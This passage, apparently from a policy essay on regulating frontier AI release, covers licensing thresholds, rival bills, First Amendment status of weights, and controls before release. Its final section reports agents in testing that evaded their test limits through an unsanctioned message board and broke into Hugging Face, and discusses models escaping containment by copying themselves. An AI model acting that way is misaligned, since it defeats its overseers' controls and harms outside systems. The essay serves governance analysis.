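The figures come from California's SB 53, which uses them mainly to determine what companies must assess and report, whereas here they limit what the government may stop. Much of that limit comes from the word "imminent". Suppose testers believe that a model has a 10% chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, yet a judge could reasonably find that nothing is imminent, because there will most likely be no such attack in the coming year. Requiring imminence is easier to defend for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off when the danger gets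 closer. With open weights, it may be too late to prevent a danger by the time it is imminent.

Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. This would stop them from paying more for a favourable result, but a company that also chooses its evaluator may not rehire a strict one.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The argument has some merit, since officials stopped Fable in June without first proving anything to a judge, and the draft would also override some state laws. A company whose model had been stopped this way might reply that this is why the government should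 have to prove its case. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the company said after the criticism that it would revise the draft.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's public framework in June had proposed testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration. Aircraft makers have to satisfy the regulator before they can sell a design. Under the draft bill, AI developers could by default release a model without first satisfying the regulator.

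Amodei's outline in November was stricter than the draft. It includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would end up with rules that suit them. Testing costs favour large firms, since a $10 million test is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million. But the waiting period would fall mainly on whoever is ahead, so profit alone does not easily explain why a market leader would want it. The objection is stronger against the tests than against the wait, and exempting developers of weaker models would partly answer it.

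The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's rules for advanced AI, including the lack of agreed limits on acceptable risk, of evidence of safety before release, and of any power to halt a model. The committee insists that decisions about acceptable risk belong to the government, accountable to Parliament. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation, but it isn't a regulator, and companies don't have to act when its assessment differs from theirs. The committee would combine several approaches, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. These would be difficult to apply to most of the leading models because, as the committee acknowledges, firms based in the United States and China develop them.

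The committee also calls for stronger safeguards where a release is irreversible. Officials could apply this to the 38 unresolved models in the example by letting developers host them under monitoring while more evidence comes in, but requiring proof of safety before anyone publishes the weights. The burden of proof would then depend on whether a mistake could be corrected. A developer of open models would object, somewhat fairly, that a small laboratory may be able to publish weights but not run a hosted service.

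RAND's scheme is the closest to dangerous goods law. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026) sets out an "if-then" framework for AI tools used in biology. Each hazardous ability has a threshold, and each threshold triggers responses that officials have worked out beforehand, much as an entry in the Dangerous Goods List determines the conditions for transport. Under a hypothetical rule of this kind, if a tool could redesign a toxin so that DNA suppliers no longer recognised it, suppliers would have to update their screening before the developer released the tool. Officials would not need to estimate how many people want to make the toxin. The framework would also reach specialised tools, unlike SB 53, which covers only general-purpose models.

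Setting the response in advance saves time and makes it harder to bargain afterwards. It also means people argue about acceptable risk earlier, when they decide what goes on the list and how strict the response should be. A list can't include an ability that nobody has thought of, and lists of pathogens had the same problem.

Rules like these cannot work until someone builds the tests and trains people to run them. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this criticism of a proposal that OpenAI published shortly before Anthropic's framework. OpenAI specified its plan to override state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would carry out the assessments. If Congress passed a law with those gaps, state protections could disappear before the federal ones worked.

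### Would a licence for weights violate free speech?

Licensing AI release in the United States raises a legal problem that medicines regulators rarely face. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to "prior restraints", which block speech before it is published. If model weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them would somewhat resemble requiring a licence to print a newspaper.

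The leading case is about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused it. A federal court held that the program's source code was speech, and an appeals court agreed because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other. The appeals court expressly left out object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. It then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling isn't binding, although other courts often cite it.

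Rozenshtein argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that weights are more like object code. A programmer can read the short program that defines a small model, but even an expert learns nothing from looking at the billions of numbers training produces. Rozenshtein adds that conveying information about themselves isn't enough to make weights speech, and quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it but doesn't turn the padlock into speech.

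Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar view. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans are partly expressive and partly structural. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not weights. Mark and Scher think a licensing system would probably survive in court even if the amendment did apply. They are less hopeful about classifying AI research as secret, as the United States does with some nuclear research, because the government would have to show that publishing it posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

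Barthold (2026), however, argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects what models write, because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. Barthold also sees a company's choices about training data and guardrails as editorial decisions, like a newspaper's. If courts agreed, a law requiring a model to refuse certain questions could be harder to defend than a law on model weights.

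Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, but notes that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That reply holds only while the hosted version stays online. A rule that restricts the release of weights, which is irreversible, but leaves hosted access open would therefore face a weaker free-speech objection than a rule that blocks both.

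Since the question is unsettled, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system from the start. The Supreme Court imposed such protections on film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), requiring censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and carry the burden of proof. Applying the same requirements to weights would move American law towards the allocation in Anthropic's draft, where the government must prove danger, and away from the FDA's. Whether judges classify weights as speech could therefore determine whether models with inconclusive test results can be released.

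Mark and Scher expect more legal trouble from administrative law than from free speech. Congress would have to pass a new statute, because courts no longer let agencies claim such large powers from old ones. The agency would then have to write rules through procedures that can take longer than the life of several models. Thresholds fixed in the statute would go out of date, but an agency that set them itself would have to move faster than agencies usually do.

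### Exposure before release

All these designs rely mainly on a decision about release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing at OpenAI, so no such decision could have stopped them. They had got round the limits of the test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. Onwurah asked what companies must report about such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

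The incident also undermines an assumption in Anterola and colleagues' estimates, which attribute almost no added damage to a model kept inside the company. That may be right for damage by human criminals, who can't get at the model, but it leaves out the harm a model does by getting out. A model with internet access can reach other people's computers even if nobody has bought access to it.

Internal use is also growing. In November, the AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were using existing models to help build new ones, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the exchange in which Burnham read out the letter. A company might keep its strongest model from the public and still run thousands of copies every day with access to the company's code. For some dangers, that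 could create more exposure than a cautious public release.

The older regimes also impose controls before the point of sale. Researchers must tell the FDA about a drug before giving it to the first volunteer, and American nuclear regulators require one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. For AI, this suggests separate permissions for training a very capable model, using it inside the company, and releasing it. Mark and Scher would also borrow the nuclear idea of building accident prevention into the plant, for example by keeping a model disconnected from outside networks. *Guardrails for growth* lists weak controls on training, internal use and containment among Britain's gaps, and Amodei's outline would let officials act during training. Anthropic's draft names models that evade their developers' controls as a danger, but a break-in like July's would probably not justify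 a halt unless it signalled something much worse to come.

Controls this early would slow safety work as well as other research if they required a permit for every experiment, because researchers have to run a dangerous model to find out what it can do and to develop safeguards. Dangerous goods law handles a similar problem by letting samples of unknown hazard travel in small packages under strict conditions. A developer could similarly run a few copies of an untested model with no internet connection until the first results are in. But the rule for samples excludes suspected explosives and infectious material, and a model that can copy itself to another computer is more like those. Limiting the number of copies would therefore protect people only if the containment worked.
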